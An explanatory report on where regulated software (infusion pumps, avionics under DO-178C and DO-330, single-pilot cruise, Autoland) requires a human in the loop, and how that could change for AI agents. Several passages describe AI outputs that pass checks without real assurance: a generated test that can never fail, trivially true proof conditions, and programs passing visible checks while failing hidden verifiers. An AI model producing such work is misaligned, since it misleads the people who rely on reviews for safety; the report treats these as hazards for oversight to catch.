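# Human oversight requirements in regulated software, and how they could be rewritten for AI

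## What does it mean for a rule to require a human in the loop?

Regulated software is software that a public authority supervises because its failure can injure people or cost them money. It runs in aircraft, medical devices, drug factories, banks and cars. Different bodies wrote the rules for these fields in different decades, but many of the rules rely on a person to read the code, watch the machine, sign the order or approve the release. Some rules state this outright, while others leave it unsaid because their drafters knew of no other way to do the task.

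Such an arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the person must prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises a consequential action, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the model. People no longer keep these meanings separate, and they now use the phrase for arrangements that have little in common.

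### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) usefully distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce a result without the person, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process produces a result anyway, but the person could have stopped or altered it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The distinction does not depend on effort or attention. A manager who signs every release unread is in the loop, because nothing ships without the signature. A technician who watches a screen all night, able to stop the process but never intervening, is on the loop.

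At the fifth level of an older scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale presents this as one more step towards autonomy, which makes the difference easy to miss. Baum and Laux see it as the step at which the person's role changes in kind. If the person is away, the computer still acts at level six but not at level five.

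People on the loop can also act at different times. They may watch the system live, read its logs afterwards and correct its future behaviour, or set its limits in advance. Only those watching live can intervene in a case while the system is handling it.

Legal writers often define the loop more broadly. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) include anyone involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, including some people whom Baum and Laux would place on the loop. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the law regularly puts people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do the job. They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. An elevator has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes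 choosing the floor.

### One pump, five people

A hypothetical infusion pump, a device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate, makes the roles easier to tell apart. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises pump makers in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which it still listed as final in September 2026. FDA lists software error messages, failed alarms, and the delivery of too much or too little fluid among the most frequent problems in the reports it had reviewed.

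Suppose a pump manufacturer rewrites the routine that converts a prescribed dose into a flow rate. A doctor orders 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute for an 80-kilogram patient, and the bag holds 1,600 micrograms of drug per millilitre. The patient needs 5 × 80 × 60 = 24,000 micrograms an hour, so the pump should deliver 24,000 ÷ 1,600 = 15 millilitres an hour.

Regulators distinguish two kinds of check on the new routine. Verification is objective evidence that the design's outputs meet the requirements its makers set, and validation is objective evidence that the finished product serves its intended use. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training talk for manufacturers, summarizes verification as "I made the product correctly" and validation as "I made the correct product". For the pump, verification means feeding in the three numbers and getting 15. Validation means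 having real nurses use production pumps. If the scales on one ward show pounds, a nurse might type 176, which the pump would treat as kilograms, and the patient would receive 33 millilitres an hour, more than twice the intended dose. The code would still pass verification because it does what its specification requires, so only validation would expose the fault.

Five people stand around this change, and each represents a role that recurs across regulated software.

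| Role | Person in the example | Task | Gate or switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Code reviewer | Reads the new routine and its test results during development | Gate, if the change cannot go forward without the review |
| Approver | Release approver | Signs the new version so that it can ship | Gate |
| Licensed decision-maker | Prescriber | Chooses the drug and dose and signs the order | Gate |
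| Operator | Nurse | Programs and starts the pump, then answers its alarms | Gate at the start, switch afterwards |
| Person who reconsiders | Complaints reviewer | Reopens the matter after a patient gets the wrong dose | Switch for later patients, too late for this one |

Under US medical device rules, the manufacturer reviews and approves its own designs. The rules don't require a line-by-line reading of code. The closest requirement is the design review, a formal meeting where representatives of the departments concerned and other specialists evaluate the results of a design stage. When a design changes, the manufacturer must review the change, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it before putting it into effect. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which rewrote these requirements, explains that an "approved" document has a signature and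 a date. The signature may be electronic, but that leaves open whether the signer must be a person.

Hospital law governs both the prescriber and the nurse. *Condition of participation* (2020), the federal rule on hospital nursing in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a round-the-clock nursing service that a registered nurse provides or supervises. Under the 2021 text of the same section, nursing or other personnel must administer all drugs or supervise their administration, and an authorised practitioner must sign the order. A pump may therefore deliver the drug as long as someone supervises it. The rule makes an exception for flu and pneumococcal vaccines, which staff may give under a physician-approved hospital policy after checking that the patient has no reason to avoid them. For these vaccines, physicians make their judgement before any particular patient arrives, much as people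 set limits in advance in Baum and Laux's account.

The complaints reviewer acts after something has gone wrong. *Control of records*, in the July 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the manufacturer to keep records of the review, evaluation and investigation of any complaint about a device's possible failure to meet its specifications. This is a looser fit than the other four because a complaint about a pump is not a legal appeal, and the person who makes it cannot force a new decision. In lending or public benefits, where a machine may have refused someone, the equivalent reviewer reconsiders that person's case.

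A role describes what the person does, but not why a legislator wanted a person there. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons. The person may be there to correct errors, to take over when the system breaks down, to give reasons for a decision, to protect the dignity of those it affects, to carry the blame, to serve as proof that something has been done, to slow the process, to keep a job in existence, or to connect the system to its users. Policymakers rarely state which they have in mind. If the pump's release approver signs in order to catch mistakes, a machine that catches more of them is at least a candidate for the task, but if the signature exists so that a named individual answers for the release, better error detection does not make the machine a substitute.

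### Three strengths of requirement

The pump needs a prescriber because of a binding mandate, a rule with legal force that requires a person to perform the task. An order without an authorised practitioner's signature doesn't meet the rule, however good the software that proposed the dose. The rule applies even though its drafters weren't thinking of algorithms. Crootof and colleagues use prescribing as an example of a law that requires a human in practice although nobody wrote it for that purpose, and they think words such as "a person" or "an individual" in existing laws probably still mean a human being.

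Other rules use a scope condition, which lets a company choose whether a person checks its software's output but regulates the software more strictly if no one does. Under a US statute of 2016, software that gives recommendations to a health professional is likely to escape regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for them. A company may remove the professional, but then faces a costly approval process. Developers take this into account. Crootof and colleagues cite Sepsis Watch, an alert system from Duke University, whose team worked closely with officials to make sure that it qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. They add that the condition depends on what the designer intends, so software may meet it even if it could run without a person.

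The third strength is a built-in assumption, meaning that a requirement or safety calculation works only if a person is present, whether or not the text mentions one. FDA defines the infusion pump system to include the patient and the user along with the pump, the tubing and the network. Many pumps can detect air in the line or a blockage and sound an alarm. If a manufacturer counts that alarm as protection against the hazard, the calculation depends on a nurse being within earshot and free to come. Without the nurse, the alarm may still meet every written requirement, but it no longer protects the patient. Searching the rulebook for the word "human" will not find these assumptions.

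The three can be hard to tell apart. The US device rule requires manufacturers to inspect labels, and "inspect" might equally cover a check by a camera. But FDA permits automatic label readers only where human oversight follows, and it wants a designated individual to examine at least a representative sample of the labels the machine has checked. It gives two reasons. Manufacturers have had to recall devices after automated readers missed errors, and the readers often store only the base label, so they don't check expiry dates or control numbers. These problems belong to a particular generation of machines. A reader that checked every expiry date would answer part of the objection, but the human check would remain until FDA changed its position.

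The change needed to let a machine take over depends on the strength of the requirement. If it is a binding mandate, somebody with legal authority has to amend or reinterpret it. If it is a scope condition, the company can replace the human without a rule change, provided it accepts the stricter rules that then apply. If it is a built-in assumption, engineers must first find another way to provide the protection the person gave.

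### Statute, regulation, guidance, standard

A text's legal force also depends on who issued it. Statutes, which legislatures pass, rank highest. The statute for US medical devices is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which empowers the FDA to make rules on how companies design and manufacture them. A rule that an agency makes under such a power is called a regulation. It has the force of law, but the statute prevails if the two conflict.

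Guidance is weaker. It sets out the agency's current thinking. FDA states in its pump guidance that the guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and that "should" means recommended. For instance, FDA recommends that makers submit a safety assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by scientific evidence, that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use. A company may take another route that satisfies the law, but it then has to persuade the regulator, and many companies presumably find the recommended route cheaper.

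A consensus standard comes from outside government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, first published ISO 13485, its quality standard for medical device makers, in 1996. Following it was voluntary, but it has since become compulsory by several routes. Registered manufacturers in many countries must comply with it, and so must US companies that export. The US rule doesn't cover component makers, but their customers' contracts can impose the same duties. The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation adopts an outside document as part of itself. FDA did this in its 2024 rule, in force since February 2, 2026, which gives the standard "the same force and effect" as the regulation's own words. FDA adopted only the 2016 edition, so if ISO rewrote a clause to let software perform a review, US law would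 not change until the agency amended its rule.

A requirement to involve a human can weaken as it passes through these layers. The old US regulation required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. FDA dropped this explicit requirement when it adopted the ISO text in its place. When commenters raised this, FDA acknowledged it and answered that the ISO clause gives companies enough flexibility to balance their resources against the value of independent review, and that a successful quality system will need an approach similar to the old one. Including an outsider in the pump's design review thus went from a binding mandate to something closer to an expectation. The rule that made this change was meant for international harmonisation and had nothing to do with AI.

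### Why the wording has begun to matter

For most of the time these rules have existed, their requirements for human involvement needed no justification. Crootof and colleagues observe that some laws were written before technology made it sensible to ask whether a person should take part in a decision. AI systems now write much new software and carry out long tasks by themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that human approval of each action is inherently impossible for an agent that plans and acts over many steps. Human monitoring, or being "on the loop", is not an easy substitute because it requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

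Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human in the loop as the present default, and many expected a shift to human on the loop as confidence grows. In one defence surveillance case, the interviewee said that the person was kept in the loop by a national law requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions, not by a technical limit.

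At the pump company, an AI agent might now rewrite the dosing routine, write and run the tests, and prepare the release record in an afternoon. The rule still requires review and approval before the change takes effect. But its drafters pictured a human engineer whose work a colleague could question. If the colleague is a second copy of the same model, the company has two reviews on file, but they may not be independent.

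## Which checks on avionics software must a person perform?

The rules for avionics, the electronics on board an aircraft, already cover whether a machine's check can count as independent. They are in DO-178C, the guidance companies follow to get software for commercial aircraft approved. The US standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C in January 2012.

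The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, but it isn't law. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) lets a company choose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for each product. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies to its software. In 2021 a joint EASA and FAA task force delivered criteria for accepting other standards in place of DO-178C.

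### Reviews, analyses and independence

Engineers first assess what would happen if the software malfunctioned. They then assign it a level, from A, where a failure can be catastrophic, to D, where the effect is minor. Software with no safety effect is level E, and DO-178C imposes almost no requirements on it. The level determines which objectives the company must meet, such as making sure the source code conforms to the project's coding standards.

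A company shows that it has met a verification objective through a review, an analysis or a test. In a review, someone inspects an item, often with a checklist, and judges qualitatively whether it is correct. An analysis produces evidence that anyone should be able to reproduce by running it again on the same item. DO-178C lets companies choose how to hold reviews. AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024) describes two common methods: a walk-through, in which the author leads colleagues through the work, and a more formal inspection, in which a moderator leads a team that checks the work against set criteria.

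Reviews and analyses have 31 objectives, according to the AdaCore article. On a conventional project, where engineers write the requirements in ordinary language, one tool checks the coding rules and another checks that the source code is accurate and consistent. The other 29 objectives depend on review. At level A, 16 of the 31 require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's developer must verify it. At level B, 7 do, and at levels C and D none do, so engineers there may review their own work.

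Section 6.2(e) makes human review the default, but a company can use a tool instead if it shows that the tool does the job as well. The section's definition of independence refers to a person, and the next sentence reads, "A tool may be used to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity." Equivalence is hard to show because the tool has to match a process that the standard's drafters built around people. AIA, a US aerospace industry association, describes the standard's processes as minimising errors through human actions in design, implementation and verification.

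### How a tool earns the right to replace a check

The procedure for showing equivalence is called tool qualification and is set out in a companion document, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe). *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee behind DO-330 thought tools could be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis, and wanted companies to use them provided that each was at least as dependable as the manual process it replaced. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* gives the same test as DO-178C's own statement of purpose.

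The company first asks whether the tool needs qualification. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a tool needs qualification if the company uses it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. If people check everything the tool produces, they provide the assurance and the tool doesn't need to be qualified.

The next step is to classify the tool under DO-178C by the harm an error in it could do. A code generator falls under criterion 1 because it writes part of the airborne software and could insert an error. A checking tool can only fail to detect an error, and its criterion depends on what the company uses its result for. If a code checker compares source code with the coding standard, and the company uses the result only to show that the code meets that standard, the checker falls under criterion 3. If a tool proves that a calculation can never overflow,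 and the company also uses the proof to skip some of its tests, the tool falls under criterion 2 because the company has used its result to drop a check on something else.

Pothon explains that the extra claim matters because DO-178C relies on several successive filters, each of which may catch what the others missed. A company that drops a filter because of a tool's result therefore needs more confidence in the tool.

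The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also removes or reduces other checks (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
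| Miss an error in the item it checks (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) asks the agency's engineers to confirm that a company has assigned the right qualification level to a software tool, given how the company uses it.

At TQL-5, the tool's user is responsible for qualifying it and needs no data from the tool's maker to do so. The user writes operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for this project, and installs the tool where it will run. Tests there must show that the tool meets those requirements. The user must also validate the requirements by checking that they are complete and relevant to the objective the tool is supposed to satisfy, and examine the tool's known problems for any that might limit its use.

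Under the stricter TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe all of its functions, including those the project never uses, and someone must verify that the tool complies with them. The documents must also describe its architecture in more detail. By TQL-1, the rigour approaches that for level A flight software.

A tool's qualification covers only a particular system, and the company must declare the intended use in its certification plan. If only the surrounding computer changes, the user may be able to assess the effect without the tool's maker. If the tool itself changes, the company must work out which parts of the verification to repeat. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that searches software for errors, warns that this is awkward for software under active development, because each release that changes what the tool can do may require a new qualification. The tool's developers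 would also need a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to ensure that projects use only the qualified version.

DO-330 also lets a company expand a tool's role as it gains experience with the tool. Pothon describes a company that qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5, keeps its other checks in place, and records what they find. If some of those checks never detect an error that the tool missed, the company can propose to drop them and seek TQL-4 for the tool, with the service record as part of the evidence. A human review could presumably be one of the dropped checks.

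### Proof in place of review

DO-333 (ED-216), the supplement on formal methods, allows companies to replace some reviews with analyses. Formal methods express requirements or code in a mathematical notation, so that a program can prove statements about them. One review objective is that each high-level requirement is accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed. If the requirement is in English, someone has to read it and judge whether it meets that objective, but a formal notation makes its meaning precise and lets a tool check that it doesn't conflict with the other requirements.

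AdaCore, which sells tools of this kind, recommends writing the more detailed, low-level requirements in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. A SPARK programmer attaches a contract to each routine, stating what the routine requires and guarantees. A tool called GNATprove then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

AdaCore uses this requirement as an illustration: when input A is below 20 amperes for more than 10 milliseconds, function B must set output C to ACTIVE. If the code switches the output on at exactly 10 milliseconds and the contract requires more than 10, the proof will fail. But if whoever wrote the contract made the same mistake, the proof will succeed, and someone would have to compare the contract with the original requirement to find the mistake.

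So formal analysis can replace a person in checking the code against its contract, but a person may still need to check that the contract matches what was intended. Because the company then relies on the prover, it also has to qualify that tool unless someone checks the results in another way.

### Two ways to use a language model at level A

Suppose function B is level A software, and its maker wants to use a language model.

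In the first case, the model writes the code and people verify all of it. The company doesn't need to qualify the model, because its engineers still carry out every review, analysis and test. If it did, the model would fall under criterion 1 and require TQL-1, because the code will fly and the model could insert an error into it. The developer is presumably the engineer who prompted the model and accepted its code, so a different person must verify it where an objective requires independence.

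EASA (2026) supported this reading in a discussion paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The agency wrote that AI tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified "may not require qualification", but that a company relying on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A discussion paper isn't binding, and "may" leaves room for exceptions. DO-178C lets engineers review their own work at levels C and D, but an engineer who asks a model for code and is the only one to check it might not meet EASA's condition that verification be independent. The paper doesn't require the verifier to be a person.

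Human review of all AI-generated work has to include the tests. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks a model for a test of a temperature-conversion function. The generated test runs the function on a raw sensor reading of 1,000 and compares the result with what the same function returns for 1,000, so it can never fail. DO-178C calls for a review of test cases, and an attentive reviewer should notice the flaw. Seres, whose company sells AI tools for this work, wants projects to trace every item that a model generates and record whether someone has reviewed it.

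In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring humans to review code written by agents is a dead end, because it gives no meaningful assurance and can't keep up with the agents. Monperrus would let agents take over the goals of review. The argument is about software development in general, where a company can change its practice freely, but for level A avionics software the company would first have to satisfy DO-330.

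In the second case, engineers write function B, and a language model replaces the independent reviewer in deciding whether the source code meets the requirements. Nobody verifies the model's verdict, so the company must qualify the model. If the company claims credit only for the source code review, the model falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the company also uses the verdict to reduce testing, criterion 2 applies, and at level A the model needs TQL-4.

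TQL-5 is the lightest level, and a company can reach it without any data from the tool's maker. Seres still judges that qualification is "currently not feasible for LLMs", and what the user must show helps to explain why.

The user first needs a version of the model that does not change. An AI company may update a hosted model at any time, and the verdicts would then come from a model that the user has not tested. This is the easiest obstacle to overcome, since the user could keep a fixed copy of a model with downloadable weights. But the user would then have to either forgo later improvements or repeat the qualification work to adopt them.

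Specifying the model's behaviour is harder. A user can require a code checker to flag every line that breaks a coding rule, and can then write tests for that rule. "Flag every way this code departs from its requirements" is a much vaguer instruction. A model that catches the 10-millisecond slip in function B might overlook a similar slip in another function, and the user has no written rule for predicting which kinds of error it will find. Under DO-330, the user has to show that the tool's requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed, which is difficult if nobody can specify the limits of what the tool can do.

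The remaining obstacle is repeatability. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, points out in *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are always approximate and probabilistic, which doesn't fit well with the determinism expected in qualification. Charrier also asks whether anyone can estimate a model's false positives and false negatives, and concludes that until the standard changes, "we need a human in the loop".

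The objection that a model's answers aren't repeatable may be weaker than it seems, because a user can make its answers to the same question largely repeatable by fixing its weights and settings. This wouldn't show that the model judges a slightly different routine correctly, so the problem of specifying what the model should do remains. Human reviewers don't give repeatable verdicts either, and DO-178C allows them to rely on their judgement without requiring their error rates to be measured. If qualification is meant to provide at least as much confidence as the process being replaced, a fair test would measure the model and the reviewers on the same code.

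*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, meaning that they tend to find fault with correct code. False alarms waste time, but for function B a false acceptance is more dangerous. The same study examines how false acceptances concentrate on particular types of bug. If a model has such blind spots, its overall accuracy could be high and still be a poor guide to whether it would catch the one fault that matters.

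The two cases combine when one copy of a model writes function B and another copy reviews it. DO-330's supporting material covers a similar arrangement, in which a qualified tool verifies the output of an unqualified one. As Pothon summarises it, the company must prevent a single error from affecting both tools, for instance through separate development teams, separate development processes or dissimilar technical approaches. It must also consider components that the tools share, such as software libraries. Two copies of the same model share everything. Models from different companies would be more independent, but they may have learned from much of the same data. The supporting material predates these models and doesn't address shared training data.

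New texts may eventually settle some of this. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the aviation bodies EUROCAE and SAE planned to publish at the end of 2026. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes "trustworthy AI tools" among EASA's workstreams for 2024 to 2027. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper for comment until August 12. The draft covers advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, which raises the separate question of AI that acts in flight.

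### A prover as the reviewer

A company could also have a language model write the code and a formal verification tool check it. The model would not need to be qualified as long as the other checks covered everything it produced. The verification tool would need to be qualified, but it has a fixed version and a specification, like the tools DO-330 was written for.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) tested such a loop outside avionics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Java programs for three control systems with between 23 and 81 requirements, and three verification tools checked the programs. None of the 30 first attempts passed. When the model received the tools' error reports and tried again, all 15 runs passed within two or three rounds.

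All 30 first attempts failed, but 20 of them had errors that any programmer would have noticed at once. All ten programs for one system contained a clash with a reserved word, and all ten for another failed to compile. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers let the model see compiler errors and similar feedback but hid the verifiers' results. All 15 final programs compiled and passed every check the model could see, but each failed at least one verifier. In some runs only one of the three verifiers caught the problem, which supports DO-178C's preference for several filters.

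The researchers also had to guard against empty proofs, the formal equivalent of the temperature test that could never fail. An early version of their system had generated trivially true conditions, which the verifiers passed without proving anything. The researchers added a separate audit to catch these.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes work closer to avionics practice. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK and verified it with GNATprove. According to the paper, this cost roughly one-twentieth to one-fortieth of what such assurance cost before. The proof holds regardless of who wrote the code, which removes one reason to care whether the author was a machine. But the prover missed some defects, which the developers caught by running known test inputs, connecting the software to other real systems, and having people review the specifications.

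That last check becomes harder to drop as models are used in earlier stages of a project. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a framework in which fine-tuned language models generate high-level and low-level requirements for airborne software. If a model wrote "at least 10 milliseconds" into the requirement for function B when the aircraft needed "more than 10", the contract, the code and the tests could all contain the same mistake and still be consistent with one another. Someone who knows what the aircraft needs would have to catch the mistake in the requirement.

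## When may an aircraft system act without a pilot's decision?

Approving an aircraft's software is separate from deciding how much that software may do by itself in flight. Some systems already act without waiting for the crew. On suitably equipped aircraft, for example, the autopilot can fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre while the pilots watch. Most systems leave more to the pilots, and engineers assessing the safety of those systems count on the pilots to respond.

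### The pilot in the safety calculation

FAA and EASA guidance for large aeroplanes grades each possible failure partly by its effect on the crew. A minor failure slightly increases the pilots' workload, and a major one increases it significantly. A hazardous failure may overload them so badly that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

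The grade determines how rare the failure has to be. The limit is about one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. The grade also determines the software level.

An engineer who assumes the pilots will notice and correct a failure may therefore grade it as major when it would otherwise be catastrophic, which raises the permitted rate of that failure 10,000-fold.

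The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing graded the severity of an unintended activation in normal flight as major. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once, pull back on the controls, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and use a memorised procedure if needed. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

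The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in September 2019. It found that the crews had not responded as Boeing expected, and that Boeing's tests were unlikely to reveal this. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

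The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider how all the possible alerts together would affect pilots' responses, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. It recommended the same for other airliners, along with better ways to validate manufacturers' assumptions about pilots.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and completed the flight, so the crashes don't show that pilots are a poor safeguard in general. Pilots' responses vary, but Boeing's calculation assumed only one. Replacing the pilot with a machine raises a related problem, because the machine would have to take over tasks that appear only as assumptions in old safety assessments.

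### Two pilots by law

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). Some turboprops may fly with one pilot under certain conditions. US airline rules also require at least two pilots. The manufacturer of a large aircraft must also establish a minimum crew that can handle the workload, so changing the operating rule alone would not allow an existing airliner to fly with one pilot.

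The law does not require both pilots to be awake all the time. EASA's guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise and recommends 20 minutes of recovery after the nap before that pilot takes control. On longer flights, airlines can carry extra pilots who take turns to rest.

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. They argue that cockpits already have enough automation for this, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on long-haul flights. The proposal might also eventually lead to flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing.

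### What happens when one pilot sleeps

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether such a cruise could be as safe as one with two pilots on duty. Rutten and colleagues published the final report in June 2025. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and system failures. The researchers then went through a list of events, from a change of altitude to a fire, and asked what would be different with one pilot resting. They assumed a rest period of 150 minutes, including time to wake up and take part in a handover briefing.

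If the pilot flying becomes ill, someone or something else has to notice. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation. A second pilot can notice sweating, odd remarks or illogical inputs, and ask questions. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a pilot may make no inputs for a long time during a quiet cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and many cargo flights have none.

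The lone pilot may also fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Waking the colleague doesn't immediately restore a crew of two, because the literature suggests grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. A fixed recovery time may be unrealistic, since most participants in the failure experiment had difficulty keeping to it, and some said a captain would not stand aside during an emergency.

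A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. Nobody corrected the error until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks, but not all of a pilot's decisions. The lone pilot would have to check the rest themselves.

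The pilot flying would also have to stay belted in for the whole period. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, less than the 150 minutes the study assumed.

Some findings were negative, but crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as they did otherwise. However, the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot had already reached the cockpit when the fire began, so it provides little evidence about how crews would handle a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep.

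Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated, which is a weaker claim than that the proposal is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use for monitoring pilots and supporting handovers, so nobody could judge how well these would work. The manufacturers have to supply the evidence because they want to change the rule.

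### Who wants the second pilot to stay

EASA limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. It says it will now concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, including systems that reduce workload and watch for drowsiness or incapacitation. EASA will consider smaller crews only if such systems prove their safety benefit in normal two-pilot service.

Pilots' representatives are less open to the idea. The international federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) submitted *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* to the UN's aviation agency in August 2025. The paper describes the risks as beyond tolerable levels. The federations want automation to assist two pilots and never to replace one. They also point out that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, a benefit that an assessment of a single flight would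 not capture.

Both sides have an economic interest, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft and unions want to protect their members' jobs. The expected savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training, and saw little financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA say that no data exist on the effects of long periods alone in the cockpit, and that it is unclear how anyone could collect them. EASA's plan addresses only part of this problem. Two-pilot flights can show how often a monitoring system misses drowsiness that the other pilot notices, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone. Simulators can help with that, although falling asleep in one doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

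### Landing without a pilot

Regulators have approved a system that can land a small aircraft without a capable pilot. The FAA certified Garmin's Autoland on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop, in May 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It selects an airport based on the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, sends air traffic control updates on its actions, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. If the pilot recovers, they can switch it off.

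Approving Autoland seems much bolder than letting an airline pilot sleep, but the safety standard is far easier to meet. Extended minimum-crew operations have to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. When Autoland is needed, the alternative may be a passenger who has never flown, so even a system with a noticeable failure rate could save lives. The approval also doesn't remove the pilot, because a flight still has to start with a qualified one.

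The first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure with two pilots and no passengers on board. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system started automatically, and the pilots, who had put on oxygen masks, decided to leave it on while they monitored it. The system's automated radio message announced that the pilot was incapacitated, although both were conscious. The landing showed that Autoland could handle a real emergency, but the pilots were still "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms, because they were watching throughout and could have stopped it.

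### EASA's levels of AI

EASA described four levels of AI in aviation in its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, based on how the system and the person share the work. These levels are separate from software levels A to E.

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
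| 1 | Helps someone to understand a situation or make a decision | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person | Oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | May be somewhere else, or absent |

At level 1, nothing happens until the pilot acts on the system's advice. At level 2, the system can act without the pilot approving each action, and the pilot may only turn it on or off.

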